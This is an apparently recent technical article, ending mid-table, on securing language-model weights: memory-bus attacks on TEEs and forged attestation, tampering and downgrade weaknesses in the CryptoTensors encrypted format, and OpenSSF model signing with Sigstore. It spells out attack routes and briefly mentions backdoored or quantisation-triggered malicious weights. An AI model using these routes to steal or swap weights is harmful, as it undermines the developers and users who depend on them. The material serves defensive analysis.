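AMD introduced ciphertext hiding to stop the hypervisor from observing encrypted memory, but it does not stop an attacker who monitors the physical connection to memory. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, even though its developers wrote the signing code to avoid revealing secrets through timing or memory access.

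| Attack | Physical access | Equipment | Systems broken | What the attackers did | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM | A memory module, once | About $10 | SEV-SNP before AMD's startup check | Replayed an old measurement to get a false report | No freshness |
| Battering RAM | Interposer on the machine | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Read, corrupted and replayed protected memory | No integrity or freshness |
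| WireTap | Interposer on the machine | Second-hand electronics | SGX with DDR4 | Read an attestation key | Deterministic encryption |
| TEE.fail | Interposer on the machine | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Read attestation and other signing keys, and forged Intel reports | Deterministic encryption |

WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, according to a statement from the WireTap researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Intel recommends the optional TDX-style tags against attacks that create duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM, but those tags would not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which only read data.

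*TEE Anchor* (2026) treats deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. This is fair, because a replayed block decrypts correctly only if the encryption hasn't changed since the attacker copied it. However, changing the encryption on every write would not be enough to stop replay. The processor would have to record each change, and if it stored the record in ordinary memory, an attacker could restore an old version of it along with the old data. Classic SGX needed its integrity tree for this reason.

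For a language model, the decryption keys are a much more practical target than the weights, because one stolen key gives access to the whole encrypted file. An attacker who records the memory traffic can recognise a block only after learning which plaintext its ciphertext represents at that address, and a block of eight weights has far too many possible values to list.

Protecting attestation keys alone would not solve this. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system in which every participating machine holds the same master key inside an SGX enclave. They extracted one machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. If a company gave all its servers the same model key, compromising one server would similarly expose that key.

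### Passing NVIDIA's check without protection

TEE.fail also affects GPU workloads, although the researchers did not extract an NVIDIA key. The customer normally receives one report about the CPU's TEE and another about the GPU. The GPU report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in the right state, but the customer relies on the software in the CPU's TEE to confirm that this GPU is doing the work.

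Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU report with the stolen Intel key, then obtained a genuine GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own. Both reports passed, even though the workload ran without any TEE protection. A random number from the customer would show that the GPU report is new, but it wouldn't necessarily expose the trick, because the attacker could forward the number to the other computer.

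They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One was a front end for a language model. An operator in that position could read prompts that users believed were private, receive the decryption key for a company's weights, or answer with a different model from the one named in the attestation.

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD both say that these attacks fall outside what they promised to prevent. Intel's reply to WireTap and Battering RAM says that its AES-XTS memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. Intel notes that it published this limit in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5 systems with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon or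 Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

The vendors documented these limits in their technical papers. The limits are still awkward in a cloud because, as Asad and colleagues acknowledge, the company that operates the hypervisor usually also owns the building. SEV-SNP's design treats that company as a possible attacker when it runs the software but as trusted when it handles the hardware. Chuang and colleagues found applications that used TEEs solely to avoid trusting the operator, including networks that anyone could join from any location by presenting a valid attestation.

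The boundary isn't fixed, either. AMD responded to BadRAM with a firmware check, even though the attack normally requires physical access. Interposers are harder to deal with because Intel has said that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors. TU Graz's 2026 talk *Past the Perimeter* describes how duplicate addresses created at run time defeat the firmware defences that followed BadRAM. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, calls it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

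Some attacks need only software, not physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The researchers exploited firmware flaws to extract the secret seed that the chip combines with its firmware version to derive attestation keys. Someone with the seed can therefore sign reports that falsely list newer, repaired firmware. Vendors can't dismiss this attack as outside their threat model, because SEV-SNP is meant to stop hostile software on the host.

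### What a remote customer can rely on

Attestation still removes many potential attackers. If the company rents a TEE from a well-run cloud provider, a rogue administrator or another customer who breaks into the hypervisor can't copy the weights from memory without a flaw in the TEE itself or a way to tamper with the hardware. Even TEE.fail requires someone to install a device in the server and control its operating system, which is much harder for an intruder than for the operator.

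With the Intel key from one machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports on any computer. A customer who accepts a report from any up-to-date Intel processor therefore relies on the physical security of every such processor, including those held by strangers, and not only the one in its rented server. The customer can't detect the forgery by checking the report more carefully, because the signature and certificates are valid.

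Restricting which processors a verifier accepts would help. Chuang and colleagues found that, by 2026, several blockchain projects were adopting lists of approved individual processors or checks that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. Intel says that a platform's owner can identify the certificates of the machines it controls. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse TEEs alongside the vendor's own attestation.

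These measures prevent an attacker from using a key stolen from an unlisted machine, but they don't protect a listed machine from its own operator. The company must still trust the cloud provider to guard its servers, and it needs a reliable way to learn which processors belong to that provider. It can limit the damage by requiring AMD's startup check or Intel's memory tags where the hardware supports them, and by giving each server a copy of the model encrypted with a different key. If the operator is anonymous and keeps the machine at home, a valid attestation report is weak evidence about where the company's weights and prompts will go.

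## Encrypted model file formats and what they authenticate

Even inside a sound TEE, the loading software has to decide whether to accept a model file. The most common format, Hugging Face's Safetensors, stores a readable header followed by the weights as plain numbers, with no encryption, authentication tag or signature. Loading a Safetensors file runs no code from it, which makes the format safer than the older Pickle format. But anyone who can write to the file can change the weights, and the loading software can't detect the change from the file alone.

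*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension of Safetensors that adds all three. The published detail is enough for others to check what the design authenticates, and open-source code now exists.

### How CryptoTensors works

A model's weights are stored in named arrays called tensors. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 399. The Safetensors header lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, so software can load one tensor without reading the rest, which is called lazy loading. Encrypting the whole file would prevent this, so Zhu and colleagues leave the header readable and encrypt each tensor separately.

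To save a model, the developer's software does the following:

1. It generates a random key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM, which gives a ciphertext of the same length and a tag.
2. It encrypts, or "wraps", every tensor key under one master key.
3. It writes the wrapped keys, nonces and tags into the header, along with access rules and the addresses of the master key and the verification key.
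4. It signs the header with Ed25519, a digital signature scheme, and adds the signature to the header.

Loading goes as follows:

1. The loader looks for the encryption fields in the header. If they are absent, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
2. It fetches the verification key from the address in the header and checks the signature.
3. It applies the local access rules, which may depend on a device identifier or an attestation report.
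4. It fetches the master key. If a remote key broker holds the key, the loader sends it the header and measurements of the machine. The broker checks the signature and its own set of rules before releasing the key.
5. It decrypts each tensor when the program first uses it, and rejects the tensor if the tag is wrong.

The developer's signature covers the tags, and each tag covers one tensor's ciphertext, so the loader can check a single encrypted tensor against the signature without reading the whole file.

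Zhu and colleagues aim to protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of the weights. They assume an attacker who has full access to the file but no keys, and who might, for example, inspect, copy or reverse engineer it. They do not discuss an attacker who alters the file and hands it to a victim. The table applies their published loading steps to that case.

| Change to the file | Result | Basis |
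| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip bits in an encrypted tensor | The tag check fails | Follows from AES-GCM |
| Edit a name, shape, tag or access rule | The signature check fails | Stated by Zhu and colleagues |
| Flip bits in an unencrypted tensor | Nothing detects it | Deduction |
| Remove the encryption fields and insert plain weights | The file loads as ordinary Safetensors | Loading rule stated, consequence deduced |
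| Sign with a new key and give that key's address | The check passes, unless the loader already knows which key to expect | Deduction |
| Restore last year's complete file | The check passes | Deduction |

### Tensors left unencrypted

Developers can choose to encrypt only some tensors. When Zhu and colleagues encrypted 10% of the tensors in Qwen3-8B, saving the model took only about 5% longer. They suggest that users may want to encrypt only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts.

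An unencrypted tensor has no tag, and the header contains no hash of it. The signature covers the tensor's name, shape and position but not its contents, so an attacker can overwrite the weights without any key. Zhu and colleagues don't mention this. They write that the signature "ensures file integrity and authenticity prior to decryption", which is true of the header but not of the whole file.

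The documentation for the open-source library CryptoTensors describes it as based on the paper's idea but does not indicate whether Zhu and colleagues wrote the library. CryptoTensors has the same gap. In version 0.2.3, the function that decrypts a tensor held in memory returns the data unchanged if the header has no encryption entry for that tensor.

Partial encryption also makes tampering easier to plan. Most of the targeted bit-flip attacks in the earlier experiments needed the exact weights, and an attacker can read these for every unencrypted tensor. Abumandour and colleagues found that a few flips in a model's small, high-precision components were often enough to ruin it, so leaving small tensors unencrypted can be risky even though they hold little of the model's value.

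The developer could fix this by putting a SHA-256 hash of each unencrypted tensor in the signed header, which would add only 32 bytes per tensor. The loader could check each hash when it loads that tensor, so lazy loading would still work.

### Removing the encryption fields

An attacker can delete the encryption fields from the header and replace the ciphertext with a working model of their own. The signature is in the same part of the header, so it is deleted too, and nothing indicates to the loader that the file should be signed. Deleting the encryption fields alone gains the attacker little, because the loader would read the ciphertext as weights and the model would produce nonsense.

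The library behaves this way even when an application supplies its own decryption and verification keys. The code first checks for the `__encryption__` field. If the field is missing, the code reports that there is nothing to decrypt and returns before it uses either key. The project presents this as an advantage because existing programs can load both plain and encrypted files without changes.

This is the same kind of downgrade that let EFAIL's attackers turn protected emails into an older, unprotected type. The company in the running example could prevent it by setting its servers to refuse any file without the encryption fields. The rule has to be in the servers' configuration because an attacker can change anything in the file.

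### Who chooses the verification key

An attacker could make a model, encrypt it under their own master key, sign the header with their own private key, and enter the addresses of both keys. A loader that follows the published steps would fetch the attacker's verification key, find the signature valid, and decrypt the attacker's weights. The signature proves only that the signer of the header had the private key matching the verification key at that address. iMessage had a similar weakness because it accepted a valid signature from any user.

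Zhu and colleagues assume a trusted key broker and leave key distribution out of scope. This attack fails if the loader accepts keys only from a broker it already trusts and the broker has a record of which public key belongs to the developer. However, the format also allows web addresses and local files as key sources. It allows certificate chains too, but these help only if the loader checks them against a certificate authority and developer name set in advance. The paper does not describe such a check.

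An application can supply the verification key to the library directly, which overrides any key the header points to. This is the safe way to use the library. Otherwise, the library searches its registered key sources for the identifier in the header. If none of them has a matching key, the file-based source appears to open a local path that the header also supplies. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a new identifier and getting a key file onto the server at a known path, for example among the files downloaded with the model. Loading keys from web addresses or key brokers requires a plug-in.

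The project does handle this problem correctly for its own plug-ins. The library's source code contains the public key for checking them, so an attacker who supplies a plug-in file cannot also choose the key.

A bad verification key is more dangerous if the attacker leaves the address of the master key unchanged. The loader then decrypts the company's genuine tensors, while the attacker controls the rest of the header. The attacker can delete one tensor's encryption entry and substitute unencrypted weights for that tensor alone. They could also swap two layers of the same shape, because the library uses empty associated data, so the authentication tags don't cover the tensors' names. Adding the names to the associated data would prevent the swap but not the substitution. These are deductions from the code, and nobody has reported such an attack.

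The library also departs from the published order of checks. It fetches the master key before it verifies the signature or applies the local access rules. It passes those rules an empty input, so they cannot check a device identifier or attestation report. A company that wants to release keys only to attested machines would need a broker to enforce this.

### Customers who hold the master key

CryptoTensors signs AES-GCM tags, which has the known weakness that a customer who holds the master key can alter the weights and leave the developer's signature valid. To keep the tag unchanged, the customer would only need to adjust the lowest bits of a few hundred other weights, which would barely affect the model. It would be better to include a hash of every tensor in the signed header, not only of the unencrypted ones, because this would prevent the attack.

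### What encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues measured about 0.25 KB of added data per encrypted tensor, or 178 KB for the 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B, which is negligible for a model of about 65 GB.

Loading is much slower. Average loading time rose by 125.5% in NumPy and by 5,808.9% in PyTorch, two widely used Python libraries for numerical arrays. The PyTorch figure looks disastrous, but the absolute times for Qwen3-32B explain most of it:

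| Software | Ordinary Safetensors | Fully encrypted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NumPy | 41.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| PyTorch | 1.6 seconds | 95.3 seconds |
| Transformers, Hugging Face's model library | 21.2 seconds | 107.7 seconds |
| vLLM, a program for serving language models | 7.6 seconds | 111.9 seconds |

The encrypted file takes the same time to load in NumPy and PyTorch, but the baseline, an ordinary file, does not. PyTorch can use an ordinary file's weights in place through memory mapping, while NumPy copies them. Lazy loading can also delay reading the weights, so Zhu and colleagues summed the values in every tensor to force the software to read them.

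Even so, reading the file in 1.6 seconds requires about 40 GB per second, which is faster than any hard disk of the kind in their server. The file must already have been in the machine's memory, probably from an earlier run. A server that read the model from such a disk would need several minutes with or without encryption, so the relative slowdown from encryption would be far smaller.

Decryption is also a minor part of the extra work. Loading one encrypted tensor of about 300 MiB into PyTorch took 0.41 seconds:

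| Step | Time | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the encrypted data | 0.185 seconds | 45% |
| Decrypting it | 0.055 seconds | 14% |
| Converting the result to a Python object | 0.168 seconds | 41% |

Better software could avoid most of the copying, which also roughly tripled peak memory use in PyTorch. The open-source library now decrypts pieces in parallel and passes the result to Python without copying it again, but its documentation includes no comparable timings.

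Zhu and colleagues put the average slowdown in vLLM at about eight times, but their own measurements range from 6 to 20 times and average 13. The slowdown occurs only when the server starts, and afterwards the models generated text at nearly the same speed as before. An extra two minutes matters little to a company that loads its model weekly.

### Splitting a large file

One AES-GCM message holds just under 64 GiB (68.7 GB), so a model with 140 GB of weights needs at least three. Splitting the weights into pieces of a few megabytes is more practical, because the loader can check and release each piece as it goes.

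A valid tag on each piece does not show that the pieces are in the right order or that none is missing. STREAM, a construction that Viet Tung Hoang and colleagues published in 2015, solves this by putting each piece's position in its nonce, along with a flag that marks the last piece. The sender picks a value N for the file and encrypts piece number i, counting from 0, with the nonce (N, i, f), where f is 1 for the last piece and 0 for all others. A file in three pieces uses the nonces (N, 0, 0), (N, 1, 0) and (N, 2, 1).

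The loader doesn't read these nonces from the file, apart from N. It works out i by counting, and sets f to 1 when it reaches the end of the file. Any rearrangement gives it the wrong nonce for at least one piece:

| Attacker's change | Nonce the loader tries | Nonce the sender used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swaps pieces 0 and 1 | (N, 0, 0) | (N, 1, 0) |
| Removes piece 1 | (N, 1, 1) | (N, 2, 1) |
| Removes piece 2, the last | (N, 1, 1) | (N, 1, 0) |
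| Adds a piece after the end | (N, 2, 0) | (N, 2, 1) |
| Takes piece 1 from another file with the value N′ | (N, 1, 0) | (N′, 1, 0) |

In each case the tag check fails. The loader must still wait for the last piece before it runs the model, because every earlier piece of a shortened file is valid. STREAM doesn't prevent an attacker from replacing the current file with a complete older one, since the older file's nonces are all consistent.

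Each file encrypted under the same key must have a different N, the per-file part of the nonce. A common layout for AES-GCM's 12-byte nonce uses 7 bytes for N, 4 for the counter and 1 for the final flag. If N is random, the chance of a repeat exceeds NIST's limit after about 5,800 files under one key, so generating a new key for each file is safer.

CryptoTensors achieves much the same result differently. The paper's version encrypts each tensor as one message, and tensors are normally far below 64 GiB. The library's newer format divides each tensor into 2 MiB pieces and adds each piece's number to a random starting nonce. The signed header contains all the tags and each tensor's length. For 140 GB of weights, there are about 67,000 tags, which take up 1.4 MB in the header's text encoding. The nonce therefore encodes the order of the pieces, but checking how many there are and where the tensor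 ends depends on the signature, so the loader must have the right verification key.

General file-encryption tools face the same problem. Cryptomator's *Vault Cryptography* describes pieces of up to 32 KiB, each with a tag that covers the piece's number and a nonce belonging to the file. The tags prevent an attacker from reordering pieces or moving them between files. They would not reveal that whole pieces were cut off the end, because the remaining pieces keep their correct numbers.

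IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft for a general encrypted file format, also uses fixed-size pieces with authenticated encryption. It wraps the same content key separately for each recipient, so any recipient could forge the contents for the others.

### What deployed tools authenticate

At least one commercial platform supports CryptoTensors. KoalaVault's *Koava* converts Safetensors files to the encrypted format, uploads them, and can also publish them on Hugging Face. The format's Python package, CryptoTensors (2026), had a release on 2 March 2026. Other companies have built encryption into their own tools, with mixed results for integrity.

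Tensorizer, made by the cloud company CoreWeave, loads models quickly over a network. vLLM's *Loading Models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* mentions support for encrypted tensors but doesn't state whether they are authenticated. According to CoreWeave's documentation, Tensorizer encrypts data in pieces of up to 2 MiB using XSalsa20-Poly1305, which produces authentication tags. These tags should expose altered bytes within a piece. Whether Tensorizer also detects missing or reordered pieces depends on how it chooses nonces and protects its metadata.

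Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can also run encrypted models, according to Zhu and colleagues. Their comparison covers file formats and portability, so it doesn't establish whether either tool detects tampering.

Unity's *Encrypt a model*, a guide for developers who ship AI models with games and other applications, is the clearest case of encryption without authentication. Its sample code creates a standard AES object, sets the key, and writes the IV followed by the encrypted model. The code doesn't choose a cipher mode, so it uses CBC, the default in Microsoft's .NET library. It doesn't create an authentication tag or signature when saving the model, or check for one when loading it.

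An attacker with access to the file could therefore flip chosen bits in one 16-byte block, though this would garble the block before it. Loading might fail if the change hit the part of the file that describes the model's structure, but if it hit the weights, the software would probably run the altered model. The sample also passes decrypted data to the model loader as it arrives, so the loader starts interpreting the file before anything could have checked it.

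Unity claims only that nobody can read the model without the key, and this is true of the sample. Developers who also need integrity can add a tag over the IV and ciphertext, computed with a separate key, and check it before they open the file for decryption. On a player's own device, though, the application would have to contain both keys, and a player who extracted them could forge a valid file. A signature would be better there, because the application would need only the public key to verify the file.

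## How model files are signed and verified

The main standard for signing model files is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025, and the foundation published the format as a separate specification that June. An OMS signature covers every file in a model's folder, whereas the CryptoTensors signature covers one file's header.

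### From files to verdict

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains its layers. To sign a folder, the software does the following:

1. It hashes each file, usually with SHA-256. It can split a very large file into parts and hash each part.
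2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for claims about software. Each statement has subjects, which here are the files and their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them.
4. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. It adds what a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one file called a Sigstore bundle, usually named `model.sig`. The signature is "detached", meaning that it sits beside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

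The verifier first checks the signature and who made it. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed list. If someone had altered the weights in the company's folder, the comparison might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `config.json` | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| `tokenizer.json` | 03fa… | 03fa… |
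| `weights.safetensors` | b95d… | 41c8… |

The signature on the manifest is still valid, but verification fails because the last row differs. Verification also fails if a file is missing. When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed Granite model, the tool reported a mismatch.

Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing a manifest, because an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer and every signature would pass. Signing one hash of the whole folder would prevent that but would be inconvenient for users who want only some of the files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry body Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a hub that offers the same model in several file formats. With a manifest, a user who downloads only the Safetensors version can check just those files.

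### Keys, certificates and identities

The bundle includes a public key or certificate, but the verifier still needs a trust anchor from elsewhere. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing software, verification has no sensible default, so the user must configure it. OMS supports three main ways of signing:

| Method | What the verifier needs in advance | What a successful thief can do |
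| --- | --- | --- |
| Key pair | The developer's public key | Sign anything until every verifier drops that key |
| Certificate | The root certificate of an authority that vouches for the developer's key | Sign anything until verifiers learn that the authority has revoked the certificate |
| Sigstore | The signer's identity, the service that confirms it, and Sigstore's own root keys | Sign anything while in control of the signer's account, with each signature in a public log |

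A self-signed certificate gives no more assurance than a bare key. With other certificates, the choice of root matters because the published command for this method takes a certificate chain but no expected name. A user who supplied the root of a large public certificate authority would apparently accept signatures from any of that authority's code-signing customers.

Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived signing key. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the account. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key for just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the model, records the signing in a public append-only log, and discards the private key. The log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so users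 can still verify the signature years after the certificate expires.

An attacker who takes over the account, or the automated job that signs models, can still obtain a certificate. A rogue insider's signature would also pass verification, with a genuine proof that the log contains it. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents such an insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong. The log helps only if the company watches it for unexpected uses of its identity and then warns its users. Sigstore asks signers to do this, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool for the purpose.

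Developers who prefer to hold a key can keep it in a hardware device, which the software has supported since version 1.1. This makes the key hard to copy, although malware on the signing machine may still be able to use the device to sign files. A company that doesn't want its signing activity in a public log can run a private Sigstore instance. Verifiers then need that instance's root keys as their trust anchor.

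### Verifying a Granite model

IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore and publishes a command for checking them. The command has four settings that matter:

| Setting | IBM's value | Effect | Result of a careless choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | `model.sig` | Selects the bundle to check | Usually only a failed check |
| Expected identity | `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` | Names the account that must have signed | The check passes for an attacker's own account |
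| Identity provider | IBM's own login service | Names the service that must have confirmed the account | A weaker service may confirm an address for the wrong person |
| Ignored paths | `.git` and `.gitattributes` | Leaves these out of the comparison | An attacker can change anything under an ignored path |

The expected identity is the trust anchor here, so users shouldn't copy it from the bundle or from the page that offered the download.

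The identity is reliable only if the provider has checked that the signer controls the email address. If a provider let people register addresses without proof, a stranger could get a token for IBM's address. Automated jobs have longer identities, which in GitHub Actions, a service that runs such jobs, include the repository, the workflow file and the branch. This ties the signature to one job, but anyone who can change that branch may be able to change what the job signs.

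Ignoring `.git` is reasonable, since Git's own records vary between downloads and the server never loads them as part of the model. Ignoring a path to get rid of an error is dangerous. Suppose an engineer edits the chat template, the text that arranges a conversation before the model reads it. Verification fails, so the engineer adds the template to the ignored paths. An attacker can then edit it too without causing verification to fail. The engineer should instead sign the edited folder again under the company's own identity. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on files of this kind. It reports that teams often sign only the weights or packaged programs and go on changing templates afterwards, and that signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack.

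Verification can also fail without any attack. IBM warns users to fetch the large weight files before verifying, because a plain Git download may contain small placeholders instead. Its page also spells the signer's identity once with capitals and once without, so one spelling will fail if the comparison is case-sensitive. IBM gives fair warning by calling the feature experimental, but users who see harmless failures may learn to ignore failures caused by tampering.

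### An old model with a valid signature

IBM's command doesn't specify the expected model or version. Any folder ever signed with the Granite identity will pass verification, so a dishonest mirror operator could supply a different Granite model or an older release with a known flaw.

The simplest defence is to pin the model by putting the exact hash of the expected manifest in the server's settings. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes both pinning and signature checks for KServe, a program that many companies use to serve models. A pin rejects every version but one, so someone must update it for each release. A signature check accepts new releases without a settings change, but it also accepts old ones. The two work well together when engineers verify the signature as they choose a release, then pin that release on the servers.

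Developers can also use OMS to sign the version number that a server needs to detect a replay. OMS covers every file in the folder, so they can add a small file containing the model's name and version. The date in Sigstore's log is less useful because it shows when someone signed the model but not whether a newer version exists.

### Unchanged, signed and produced

People often say that a signature proves where a model came from, which runs together three claims:

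| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These bytes are unchanged | A hash from a trusted source, or a signature | Who made the model |
| This party signed them | A signature checked against an expected identity | How that party got or made the model |
| This process produced them | Signed build provenance | Whether the record is true and the process sound |

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "Signed" badge on the page for Meta's Llama 3.1 in NGC, NVIDIA's model catalogue. Users check NGC signatures with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, not that Meta produced the weights. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature doesn't protect against changes made between training and signing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, because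 an insider could alter the model in between.

SLSA, a standard for software supply chains, defines provenance records, which are separate from the signature and describe how a build system made something and from which inputs. For a model, the inputs would include the training code, the datasets and any starting model. A bill of materials lists the components but doesn't show how they were combined. ralphbean pointed out in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, on the project's GitHub page, that signatures, provenance records and bills of materials can all use in-toto statements with different predicates. The OMS software produces only the signature, while a separate project generates SLSA records for models built on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud.

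Bills of materials are often unsigned. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the IETF, notes that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Signing a bill of materials would establish who wrote it but not whether it is complete.

Customers still have to take one party's word for a model's provenance, because they can't repeat a training run that cost millions of dollars to check the record. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts this, and in its scheme customers decide whose claims to believe and withdraw their trust if a claim proves false. Google likewise made its guarantee conditional on trustworthy training infrastructure.

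Signing is useful even if the signed model contains a backdoor. A verified signature rules out changes made after signing by mirrors, hosts and anyone else without the power to sign, so the likely source is the signer or something the signer relied on. If someone finds the backdoor, the signed hashes identify the affected copies.

OMS currently allows one predicate per file, so a model that has gone through many steps could need dozens of signature files. In the OpenSSF podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), working group leader Mihai Maruseac described plans to combine these files in version 2. One proposal puts each signed claim on its own line, but he acknowledged that somebody could delete a line. A verifier can require certain claims, such as training provenance, but it would not notice the removal of a claim it did not expect, such as a report of a failed safety test. One signature over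 the whole collection would expose the deletion, though the signer would have to re-sign the collection whenever anyone added a claim.

### Quantised copies

Many people run a smaller, quantised copy of a model, often made by a third party, instead of the files the developer signed. None of the copy's hashes match the signed ones. Fine-tuning a model or converting it to another format also changes the hashes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such change requires new hashes and a new signature.

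Whoever quantises a model can sign the copy, but the signature doesn't prove that it came from the original. A dishonest party could quantise a backdoored model and sign it just as validly. Quantisation takes much less compute than training, so others can repeat it. If someone else quantises the signed original and gets exactly the same bytes, the copy is faithful.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether anyone could do this for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained a weight file, none recorded all the inputs needed. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, but nobody had recorded build details such as the compiler and its floating-point settings.

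The zero partly reflects a strict rule, because GGUF has no standard field for this information. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone willing to guess the settings could reproduce at least three of the 198 files they scored. They also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher. The model cards had enough information to reproduce only one. With the number format of each tensor and one compiler setting added, they could reproduce seven on an ordinary x86 processor.

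That setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates a·b + c. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, a and b are both 1.01, and c is −1.02. The product is 1.0201. Rounding this to 1.02 before adding c gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0001. In quantisation, such a small difference can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Turning off single rounding made the outputs identical across the platforms in their main test and had no measurable effect on quality for the one model they checked.

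An attacker could exploit a check that accepts near matches, though such a check would be easier to run. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit. They therefore propose that whoever quantises a model sign a record of the source weights, settings, calibration data and build environment, so that others can repeat the process and check for an exact match. The calibration data must come with the model, because recomputing it gave slightly different values and changed 141 of 335 tensors in one model.

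An exact match still doesn't help if the original weights are malicious. Attackers can craft weights that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised, and a correct conversion will trigger the bad behaviour.

### One signed file, two models

A signature covers a file's bytes, but programs can interpret the same bytes differently. In March 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits audited the Safetensors library and found two ways programs could read one file as different models (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, 2023).

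The Safetensors library ignored extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a Keras model to a Safetensors file, so that one program would load the Safetensors model and another would load the Keras model. The auditors built working examples and hid them in their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

The header can also be ambiguous because it uses JSON, a text format whose standards don't specify how to handle duplicate names. If a header contains two entries called `layer1` that point to different weights, some JSON readers keep the first and some keep the last. The official Safetensors library rejected such files, but other Safetensors readers accepted them.

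In either case the hash and signature would be the same for both readings. An outsider can't exploit this against a file that an honest developer has already signed, because adding anything to the file changes its hash. The attacker has to get the ambiguous file signed, for example by submitting it to a company that tests third-party models with one program, signs those that pass, and runs them with a different program.

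By April 2023 Hugging Face had changed the library to reject files with extra data at the end. The auditors also marked the JSON problem as resolved, but the fix was better documentation, which doesn't change how other people's software behaves. A company can protect itself by testing a model with the same loader it uses in production. Signing a hash of each tensor as the loader reads it would give stronger protection. The OMS software's design allows for this, but version 1.1.1 can hash only whole files or parts of files.

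### Signing a model that is also encrypted

OMS treats a model as a collection of files, so it can sign an encrypted folder as easily as a plain one. Which to sign depends on who needs to check it:

| What the developer signs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ciphertext | Anyone can check the file without the key, before decrypting it | The signature doesn't fix what the file decrypts to under another key, and every re-encrypted copy needs a new one |
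| Plaintext | One signature identifies the model, however often someone re-encrypts it | The server must decrypt before it can check, and a readable manifest lets outsiders confirm a guess about which model it is |

A developer who supplies an encrypted model to several customers should sign both:

1. Add a file with the model's name and version, and sign the plaintext folder.
2. Encrypt the folder, including that signature, with authenticated encryption. The plaintext hashes are now hidden from outsiders.
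3. Add a file that names the customer and version, and sign the encrypted folder.

The customer's server checks the outer signature and the customer's name, decrypts the files while checking their authentication tags, checks the inner signature, and only then loads the model. It needs the expected signer's identity for both signatures in advance. Naming the customer addresses the problem Davis described, in which a licensee re-encrypts a signed model for somebody else. The inner signature prevents anyone who holds the encryption key from changing the weights without detection.

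If the developer makes only one signature, I think signing the plaintext is usually better because that signature covers the weights the server will run. This assumes that the encryption is authenticated and the manifest stays secret.

In practice, model servers have sometimes supported decryption before signature checks. Kliukovkin reports that KServe can already decrypt models inside a TEE, while his signature check was still a proposal in July 2026. The encryption format, JWE, includes authentication tags, but in its public-key modes anyone with the server's public key can encrypt a file for it, so a valid tag wouldn't show who sent the file.

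### Who signs, and who checks

Adoption by publishers has begun, but there seems to be no public count of signed models, for 2026 or any earlier year.

| Publisher or hub | Position |
| --- | --- |
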